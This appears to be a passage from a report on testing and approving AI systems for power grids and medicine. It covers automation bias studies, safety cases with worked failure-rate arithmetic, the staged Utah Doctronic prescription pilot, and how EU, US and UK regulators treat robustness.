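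Only three operators rated the tool, giving a workload of zero and a usability score of 92, and Viebahn and colleagues had chosen two of them for doing very well in the first part. The study shows that operators can use the tool when it works. It didn't include poor suggestions, stressful conditions or recovery from mistakes, so it doesn't show whether operators would notice when the tool is wrong.

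### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this effect in medicine, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, based in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice.

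Half of the physicians received sound advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. These were the results:

| | Sound advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
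| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy in those cases by about 29 points before adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

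Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that relies on an experienced doctor to catch an AI's errors would still miss many of them.

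Warnings about an AI's reliability can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians that used six cases, with errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's advice on three. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other kinds of language model, so they would be least useful for errors that all the models share.

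### Skill loss

People who rarely do a task themselves may be less able to take it over. The same review cites a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After doctors began using AI to find growths, they found adenomas, a type that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

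| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen by about five points, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also used AI for a limited number of procedures. The two studies do not establish how quickly skills fade, so it is safer to have dispatchers regularly run the grid without the controller and to measure whether their performance declines.

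### Measuring recovery before and after a repair

Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess error recovery less consistently than accuracy. Like Tjhay and colleagues, testers can measure recovery by comparing runs with and without the disturbance. Recovery time runs from the start of the disturbance until performance has returned to within, say, 1% of the undisturbed run and stayed there for an hour, not counting that hour. Lost performance is the total gap between the two runs:

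loss = Σ (undisturbed performance − disturbed performance) × length of step

Suppose the frozen-meter failure cuts supply to a city that normally receives 200 MW. These could be the results before and after a repair:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut | 60 MW for 40 minutes, then 20 MW for 20 minutes | 10 MW for 90 minutes |
| Recovery time | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Lost supply | 47 megawatt-hours | 15 megawatt-hours |

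The repair reduces the lost supply by about two-thirds but lengthens the recovery by half. Whether this is an improvement depends on who loses power, since a hospital with an hour of backup power might prefer the shorter interruption without the repair.

Testers should repeat the comparison across many scenarios, giving both versions the same demand and disturbances each time. A run that ends in a blackout counts as a failure to recover, so they can report the median recovery time as long as fewer than half of the runs end that way. They should report the share of blackouts separately, because the median can be the same whether 5% or 40% of the runs end in one.

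## Turning test results into a deployment decision

A system will sometimes fail even after repairs and safeguards, so someone has to decide whether this residual risk is small enough to deploy it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim that evidence could prove wrong. "The grid controller is safe" is too vague. A better claim is that the invented controller, its guard and the dispatcher together will allow an overload that leaves customers without power less than once every 50 years on average, as long as demand stays below last year's peak.

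The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the controller, it divides dangerous conditions into groups, estimates how many failures each group causes in a year, and adds them up. Each step needs its own evidence, and each is open to doubts that could defeat it:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows which conditions are dangerous | Scenario lists from hazard analysis and incident records | Nobody on the team understood the communications network |
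| Testers know how the controller fails in each condition | Search results, with the share of planted faults found | The search never combined a line outage with a false reading |
| Failures are rare enough | Estimated failure probabilities, and records of how often each condition occurs | Staff seldom record meter faults that set off no alarm |
| The safeguards work | Fault injection and timed takeovers by dispatchers | The guard's two data sources share a communications link |

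The case also has to list its assumptions, for example that the simulator's line loadings match real ones and that the operator will install the tested version. If an assumption turns out to be false, the evidence that relies on it no longer counts.

The team can answer a doubt by gathering new evidence or by narrowing the claim. If nobody has tested the controller in storms, the team can exclude storms from the claim, provided that the dispatcher takes over before one arrives. The team should record any remaining doubts in the case, where the decision-maker will see them.

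Hodge and colleagues describe SACE, an eight-stage method for building safety cases for autonomous systems. It uses scenarios to identify hazards, test the system near the edge of its operating envelope and verify its behaviour in simulation. They note that SACE gives little guidance on how to run the simulations. Their own program records each scenario and its result, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to the runs that support it.

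### Bias towards confirming safety

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and the format requires them to support a claim that it is safe. They can be honest and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if a search in a simulator finds that a frozen meter causes an overload, the team may dismiss the fault as unrealistic, yet accept 30,000 uneventful days from the same simulator without question. Each judgement might be defensible by itself, but both favour approval.

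One remedy is to have a second team, with its own testing budget, write the case that the controller will exceed the limit. Another is to decide before testing which runs will count. The operator can also log doubts and let only the person who raised each one, or an independent reviewer, close it.

These remedies reduce the bias but don't remove it. If both teams use the same simulator, its errors will affect both teams' results, and the log will omit any doubts that nobody thought of.

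### A worked decision

Suppose tests and records give these figures for the grid controller:

| Condition | Times a year | Chance of failure each time | Failures a year | Failures a year after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropouts | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Double line outages | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Corrupted measurements | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.09 | 0.016 |

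Before repairs, the total is more than four times the limit of 0.02. Sensor dropouts happen 500 times as often as corrupted measurements but cause only a seventh as many failures. Engineers who worked on the most frequent problem first would therefore prevent few of the failures.

They instead add a guard that checks readings against a second source, which lowers the chance that corrupted measurements cause a failure from 0.7 to 0.05. They also set control to pass automatically to the dispatcher when a second line goes out. The total falls to 0.016, and the controller meets the limit.

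That result depends on how often measurements become corrupted. If this happens 0.5 times a year instead of 0.1, it causes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 failures a year with the guarded controller. This brings the total to 0.036, so the operator should reject the controller. The decision reverses at about 0.18 corrupted measurements a year.

If the figure of 0.1 comes from one event in ten years of records, it is far too uncertain to settle the matter. The chance of seeing at most one event in ten years is about 46% if the true rate is 0.18, and still 4% if it is 0.5. The records may also omit silent faults, and they provide little information about future attacks.

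The operator could make the decision less sensitive to the rate of corrupted measurements by improving the guard. If the guard failed in fewer than 1.8% of cases, the controller would meet the limit even at 0.5 corrupted measurements a year. Improving the guard may be easier than finding out how often such a rare event happens.

The table could also leave out a combination of faults. Suppose that once in 50 years a storm cuts two lines and corrupts the readings the dispatcher needs, and that half of these storms lead to a failure. This adds 0.01 failures a year and raises the total to 0.026, although neither safeguard has become worse at the job it was built for.

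### Setting the limit

The operator should set the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who sees a total of 0.036 may decide that 0.04 was acceptable all along.

A natural starting point is to compare the controller with current practice. A controller with 0.016 failures a year would nearly halve the risk if dispatchers working without it have 0.03, but would more than triple the risk if they have 0.005. The comparison has to cover the same grid and the same kinds of failure.

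The operator could set a stricter limit for severe failures, for example 0.02 failures a year in total but only 0.001 a year that affect the whole region. It also matters who loses power. A controller could reduce the total number of failures but concentrate them in one district, whose residents would bear a greater risk so that others could be safer.

Delaying deployment leads to more failures if the new system is safer than current practice. In the example with 0.03 failures a year under current practice, each year of waiting leads to an expected 0.014 additional failures. But if the controller's true rate is 0.036, waiting avoids 0.006 failures a year. Arguing that delay causes failures therefore assumes that the new system is safer, which is part of what the tests are supposed to show.

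Engineers sometimes have to keep reducing risk after a system meets the limit. Hodge and colleagues describe the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a failure costs €50 million, and another independent meter would prevent 0.004 failures a year. The meter would save an average of €200,000 a year, so if it costs €40,000 a year, the operator should install it even though the total is already below the limit of 0.02.

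Utah faced similar questions in 2026 during its pilot of an AI system from Doctronic that handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should need access to each patient's full medical record. Without that access, the system relies on the patient's answers and a record of dispensed drugs.

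They compared the pilot with ordinary practice, in which pharmacists can issue emergency refills from dispensing records and busy clinicians may approve requests without much review. They also noted that requiring a record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. They recommended encouraging patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, and noting why any patients refuse both.

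The officials acknowledged that this comparison is weak in one respect, because a pharmacist often knows the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the AI system can do neither. Recent test results also matter most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers.

They also wrote that the pilot's drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This is harder to defend, because the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes laboratory checks for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for a diuretic. In a safety case, the officials would need to resolve this contradiction before relying on the drug list as a safeguard.

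The memo also cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medication as prescribed. The problem is serious, but the pilot's benefit is only the harm it prevents by making renewals easier. Doctronic's terms of service limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The officials proposed exempting the pilot's renewals from this cap because the cap would leave patients with most of the cost of a serious error.

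### When further testing is worth its price

More testing helps the operator only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose testers have simulated 200,000 sensor dropouts and seen 40 failures. The 95% upper bound on failures from dropouts is about 0.013 a year, which would keep the total below the limit if corrupted measurements are rare. If corrupted measurements happen 0.5 times a year, the total would exceed the limit even with no dropout failures. More dropout tests are therefore unlikely to change the decision.

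Further tests of the guard would be more useful. If its failure probability of 0.05 comes from five failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound is about 0.10, which would put the total at 0.021. With 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the bound would fall to about 0.063 and the total to 0.017. At ten seconds a run, 1,000 runs take less than three hours.

Simulation can't show how often real measurements become corrupted, but engineers could compare ten years of stored readings with values calculated from neighbouring meters, which might reveal unrecorded faults. Suppose this audit costs €300,000 and the operator will reject the controller without it. If the audit has a 60% chance of supporting approval, and the controller would save €2 million a year, the audit is worth about €1.2 million for each year of use, before subtracting its cost. It is worth less if it delays the start or could be wrong, and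 nothing if the operator would make the same decision whatever the result.

### Releasing the system in stages

A staged release gives a system more authority step by step, depending on the results so far. Dai and colleagues describe six dimensions of autonomy, including which actions a system may take, whether it can commit to them without approval, how fast it acts and how people can override it. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. A plan for the grid controller could look like this:

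| Stage | Authority | Conditions for starting | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, six months | None: its commands have no effect | Estimated risk is below the limit, and tests confirm that no command can reach equipment | A command gets through |
| Advice, six months | Suggests actions to the dispatcher | Disturbances occur about as often as assumed, and its choices would have been at least as safe as the dispatchers' | In simulator drills, dispatchers accept more than one in ten bad suggestions |
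| Limited authority, one year | Uses the battery by itself, but needs approval to rearrange substations | Dispatchers take over in time in at least 95% of drills, and the guard passes fault injection | An action overloads a line, or a corrupted measurement occurs |

Dispatchers should be able to stop the controller immediately, without having to prove that something is wrong. Restarting it should require a review by someone outside the development team.

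A year without a failure is not enough to justify the next stage. Even the unrepaired controller, with 0.09 failures a year, would have a 91% chance of a year without one. The early stages are more useful for checking the assumptions behind the estimate. Six months of silent running should include about 25 sensor dropouts. If there are 50, the dropout term doubles to 0.02 and the total rises to 0.026, so the controller no longer meets the limit.

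Even one corrupted measurement helps engineers estimate how often they occur. The chance of at least one in the first year of limited authority is about 10% if the rate is 0.1 a year, and 39% if it is 0.5. Returning the system to an advisory role after the first one, even if the guard handles it, gives engineers time to revise their estimate.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot is a real example of a staged release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

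| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew prescriptions for controlled substances. It must refer complex cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review.

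The order of the phases is sensible, but the conditions for moving between them are vague. The agreement names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no pass mark for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that Phase 1 must show "consistent safety" before Phase 2 begins. Officials could therefore choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

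The patient numbers are also small for finding rare errors. If none of the first 250 patients received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 84, or about 1 in 420 after 1,250 patients without one. The agreement lists 192 drugs, so Phase 1 might include only one or two patients for many of them and none for others.

Monthly sampling in Phase 3 would find rare errors slowly. If the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a 5% sample would include a dangerous one every ten months on average, although pharmacists or patients might notice others sooner.

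Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months of Phase 1. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Counting approval by either physician raised agreement from 91% to 97%. But if no other cases received a second review, that review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also give a second physician a random sample of the approved cases. At the reported rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would not approve about 65 of these, and neither physician would approve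 about 22.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI system had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom that it failed to ask about. A stronger test would have independent clinicians question some patients directly, without seeing the system's recommendation. Utah officials said in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, that an outside evaluation had begun and that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with each other, but they gave no figures.

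The evidence from before the pilot was less relevant. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and it did not test whether the system could decide if a long-term prescription is still suitable.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that, about three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state. It also says that an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but that safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. MedCity News (2026) identifies the tester as Mindgard, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses. That commercial interest is a reason to check the findings, but they still matter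 because agreement rates for ordinary patients don't measure how the system handles deliberate attacks.

The state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They later proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and their presentation to the board reports the removal of one drug. The pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months. The early results support continuing it with a physician reviewing every renewal, but they are too limited to justify renewals without that review.

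### Events that require re-testing

Approval should apply only to the version and conditions that the testers examined. For the grid controller, these events should reopen the decision:

- Developers retrain the controller or change the line loading at which it acts. Testers need to repeat the search and the failure estimates.
- A supplier updates the software in the guard or the meters. Testers should repeat the fault injection and the tests with corrupted measurements.
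- The operator adds a power line or a large generator, or demand passes last year's peak. Engineers have to update the simulator and check the operating envelope.
- A disturbance becomes more frequent than assumed. Recalculating the total may be enough if the disturbance itself has not changed.
- The control room reduces the number of dispatchers on a shift. The operator should measure takeover times again.
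- An incident occurs that no listed scenario covers. Analysts need to find out why they missed it and look for similar scenarios.

The Utah pilot could soon undergo such changes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many referrals too cautious. The other said the company hoped to add injectable drugs once it had shown the system was safe.

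TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that vendors may change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. A less cautious version would approve some cases that the current one refers to physicians, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those cases. Before releasing such a version, Doctronic could run both versions on the same past requests and have independent physicians review every case where only the new one recommends renewal.

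## What energy and health regulators require

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK mostly require a company to show that its system is safe and let it choose the tests. Some of what they publish is binding, some is guidance, and some comes from voluntary trials:

| Sector | Binding | Guidance | Voluntary trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU power grids | AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 | Draft examples of high-risk systems | National test programmes, due by 2 August 2027 |
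| EU medical devices | Device law now, AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | Guidelines on combining the two laws, due by 1 August 2027 | The same national programmes |
| US medical devices | Authorisation before sale for most devices that carry real risk | Advice on AI software and on planned changes | |
| US power grids | General reliability standards | Joint government advice on AI in industrial control | |
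| US nuclear plants | Licensing rules | Research reports and a joint paper with Canada and the UK | |
| UK medical devices | Device regulations | | AI Airlock |
| UK nuclear plants | Site licence conditions | The same joint paper | AI sandbox |

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main safety duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can put a system in this class, including as safety components in the supply of electricity. Annex I lists product laws that can do the same, including the one on medical devices. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

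The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which covers power grids, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers medical devices. Annex III also lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a developer whose triage software is also a medical device should plan for the earlier date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on technical standards being ready.

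The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or to improve performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company therefore can't avoid the duties by selling a grid controller as an "optimiser". The hypothetical controller that relieves overloaded lines would probably be high-risk because of both its purpose and the danger if it failed.

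Whether advisory tools are high-risk is less clear. In draft examples that predate the new definition, the European Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of possible outages, because it doesn't act by itself and is only one of several precautions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, while accepting that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability. But the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the same draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because only its intended purpose counts. A controller that recommends how to relieve an overload could therefore be high-risk even if a dispatcher approves every action. The guidelines won't settle the question because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final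 authority.

### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that is on the market before the AI Act's duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of an insulin controller in July 2028 can go on selling the same design for years without meeting those duties. Medical device law still applies, and it already requires makers of programmable devices to limit the harm from a single fault. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

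It is unclear whether retraining would end the exemption. Under the original Act, a change is significant if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. A cautious operator would treat any retraining that changes the controller's decisions as significant, because the old test results would no longer describe the system.

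The AI Act's duties for medical devices may also be reduced before they take effect. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of the Act's requirements can be limited because device law gives equal protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) goes further and would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery this way but not medical devices.

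### What the AI Act requires as evidence

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The provider, usually the developer, has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider should remove risks through design where it can, then add safeguards, and then give users information and training. This is close to the order of repairs described earlier for the frozen meter. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable.

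The same article requires tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" the provider has defined in advance. The provider therefore can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but it still chooses the mark. Suppose a provider promises that its grid controller will keep the grid running at least 80% as long under random false readings as it does without them. The controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested would meet that threshold in most of their settings, yet it failed badly when a trained program chose the false readings.

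A reviewer could object to that choice under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems, and to have suitable protection against inputs designed to mislead it. However, it doesn't specify an error size, a list of attacks or a recovery time. Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This presumption doesn't cover accuracy, or robustness to ordinary faults such as a frozen meter.

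Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. But it sets no limit on response time, and a stop button is not enough if people have no time to use it. In the earlier example, the dispatcher responded too late to 40% of overloads. A provider could make a stronger case that it complies by including timed takeover drills in its evidence.

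The provider must keep signed and dated test reports in its technical documentation. For a medical device that needs outside assessment, a notified body (an organisation authorised to check products) also checks compliance with these requirements. For a grid controller, the provider assesses itself, because the Act involves notified bodies for only one type of system in Annex III, biometric systems. This is a weak point in the Act, because a blackout can harm far more people than a faulty insulin pump. A grid operator that buys a controller should ask for the full test reports and repeat the most important tests on a model of its own grid.

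Providers can also test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, an option the Omnibus extended from Annex III systems to medical devices. The Act requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions during such a test. A grid dispatcher can usually undo a switching action, but a trial of an autonomous insulin controller would have difficulty meeting this condition because a delivered dose can't be taken back.

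### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 24029

EU legislators expected technical standards to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU cited delays in preparing these standards as a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. It has asked for further standards that would let a company meet the AI Act and a product law together.

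ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, fills only part of this gap. Part 1 (2021) surveys methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal verification. Both are voluntary, and following them doesn't by itself create a legal presumption of compliance.

The second part defines properties that a tester can check. Stability means that the output stays the same, or performance holds up, when the input changes. Reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a particular state, such as a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues checked stability by counting the changed actions and measuring how similar they were to the originals, and checked reachability by counting the steps before the grid failed.

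They needed their own measurements because the standard mainly suits systems that classify inputs or predict numbers, and it doesn't specify how to score performance on each property. Unlike a classifier's answer, which doesn't affect the next image, a controller's action changes the grid conditions it has to handle five minutes later. A controller could therefore pass a stability check at every step and still empty the battery too early.

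### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. For all but low-risk devices, the company usually needs authorisation before selling the product. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. An agent that orders potassium without review wouldn't be exempt, because it isn't advising a clinician.

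A federal regulation requires a form of stress test for automated insulin controllers. The maker must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses its connection to another device, such as the sensor or the pump, and when the connection returns. The maker must also supply clinical data and a study of whether people can use the device safely. The regulation leaves the FDA to decide what performance is good enough.

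The FDA's guidance is more detailed but not binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, assess risks and explain how they will monitor the product after sale. Companies can use other methods that satisfy the law.

Separate guidance, which the FDA finalised in December 2024, explains how to agree on changes in advance. Congress authorised these agreements, called predetermined change control plans, in 2022. A plan has three parts:

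- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- the method for developing, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose a company wants to retrain the part of an insulin controller that detects false sensor readings. Its plan could allow new training data from the same model of sensor, and permit release only if the new version misses at most 2% of faults in a fresh test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company might need a new authorisation to support a different sensor, which the plan doesn't mention.

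Such a plan turns the general advice to retest after retraining into a condition of sale. The AI Act has a similar provision: a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one. In both cases, the protection depends on the tests in the plan. If the company's test set contains only sensor dropouts, a retrained version could pass even if it has become worse at detecting the low readings that occur when a patient lies on the sensor.

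### Power grids in the US

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become enforceable in the US once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards apply to grid companies whatever software they use.

The planning standard requires planners to stress-test the grid by simulating listed types of outage. To pass, the grid must generally stay within its limits after losing a single line or generator, without cutting off customers to relieve the remaining equipment. Other standards require certified operators in the control room, an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and a procedure for dealing with poor-quality data.

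These requirements aren't designed to show how a learned controller behaves. A company could simulate every outage on the list without giving its controller a false reading. Companies must test software changes to their most important control systems before using them, but that test checks whether security protections still work, not whether a retrained controller makes better or worse decisions.

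In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to test AI away from live equipment first, keep people responsible for decisions and have a way to keep operating without the AI. They also warn against relying on language models for safety decisions. The advice is sensible for a grid controller, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

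### Nuclear plants in the US

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has binding rules for safety systems, but they don't specify how to test AI. *Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022), an NRC research report on digital systems in general, explains that federal rules incorporate two engineering standards, from 1971 and 1991. Which one applies can depend on when a plant received its licence. Both require the plant's design documents to identify conditions that could interfere with a safety function and to include measures that preserve the function. A company could use a hazard analysis to show that it has met this requirement.

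The NRC then has to judge whether the analysis is good enough. Rebstock found plenty of instructions for carrying out a hazard analysis but few published criteria for reviewing one. He suggested deriving the criteria from the instructions, because an analysis is adequate if it achieves its purpose. He also urged the NRC to start writing detailed guidance. NRC staff raised the same problem after their trial of STPA.

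Rebstock's report doesn't bind the NRC and predates much of the current interest in AI. But he also argues that hazard analysis may be the only way to gain adequate assurance for all but the simplest digital systems. If he is right, the missing review criteria are an even bigger problem for AI, because a reviewer can't read a neural network's rules as they can with ordinary software.

In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC describes levels of autonomy, from systems that only provide information to ones that act without people, and expects closer scrutiny at higher levels. In a 2024 paper, the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators also consider the consequences of a failure. Under that approach, a program that schedules inspections needs much less evidence than one that controls a cooling pump. The paper offers principles for developers and doesn't replace any country's licensing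 rules.

### Trials run by UK regulators

British regulators have used voluntary trials to find out where their rules don't suit AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, in which companies work with the regulator on problems that existing tests don't handle well. The first round, which ended in 2025, covered language models that make up information, explanations that clinicians can use, and ways to detect when a product's performance declines after installation.

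These topics match AI weaknesses found in the clinical studies described earlier, such as explanations that cite features missing from an image. The trial involved only a few products, so it is better evidence of which questions regulators need to answer than of how often medical AI fails. Taking part doesn't count as approval, so a company still has to meet the ordinary device regulations before selling its product.

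The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a smaller exercise with the Environment Agency and published the outcome in 2023. Regulators and industry specialists discussed how companies might justify two possible uses of AI at nuclear sites. An exercise like this can expose gaps in a safety argument at little cost, but it doesn't produce a failure rate because it doesn't test an AI system under a disturbance.

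ONR's binding rules set goals and leave the method to the operator, who needs an adequate safety case and must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. British practice does include one fixed number, the once-in-10,000 limit that Littlewood and Strigini cite, but it caps the reliability an operator can claim for safety software and isn't a target the software must meet.

### Flexible rules or fixed pass marks

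Under all these sets of rules, a company can have a duty to make its AI robust without knowing which disturbances the AI must withstand or how often it may fail. ONR argues that flexible, goal-based rules can accommodate new technology, including AI. The EU AI Act also uses flexible wording, requiring an "appropriate" level of robustness.

There are good reasons for this. The same failure rate can cause very different amounts of harm, since a controller for a national grid puts more people at risk than one for a small industrial network. Technology also changes faster than legislation, and developers could train their systems on the required scenarios if these were fixed and published.

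Researchers who measure robustness tend to want more precise rules. Tjhay and colleagues object that the AI Act requires robustness without saying how to measure it, although they set no thresholds themselves. Shen and colleagues argue that medical language models need stress tests as well as accuracy tests. They class a model as healthy if it reverses fewer than 10% of its correct judgements under stress and scores above 2.5 for extracting facts. DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro meet both thresholds. GPT-5 fails because it reverses an average of 16% of its correct judgements, and the compressed Qwen model fails because it scores only 1.47 for extraction.

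Using two boundaries is a good idea, because the compressed model would have passed on its flip rate alone. But these numbers are not ready to become law. The extraction score has the scaling problem described earlier, and each flip rate comes from few cases. On the contradiction cases alone, Gemini 3 Pro reversed 4 of 39 correct judgements, or 10.3%, and one fewer reversal would have put it under the 10% limit. Its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Shen and colleagues also want hospitals to match a model to the setting in which it will work, which is hard to reconcile with one pass mark for all of medicine.

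Fixed thresholds work better for a narrow, measurable task. For example, the FDA sets them for glucose sensors that can feed automated insulin controllers. When a sensor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), its reading must be within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value often enough that the lower 95% confidence bound on that rate exceeds 85%. In a study with 200 independent readings in this range, at least 179 would have to be that close. Because the rule uses a confidence bound, a company can't pass with a few lucky readings. The rule also forbids the most dangerous errors, in which the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL while the true value is above 180 mg/dL.

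The regulation for the controllers that use these sensors contains no such numbers. A sensor reading has one correct value at each moment, but the best insulin dose depends on what the patient eats and does over the next few hours. Similarly, a grid controller may have several acceptable actions, and the best one depends on what happens next.

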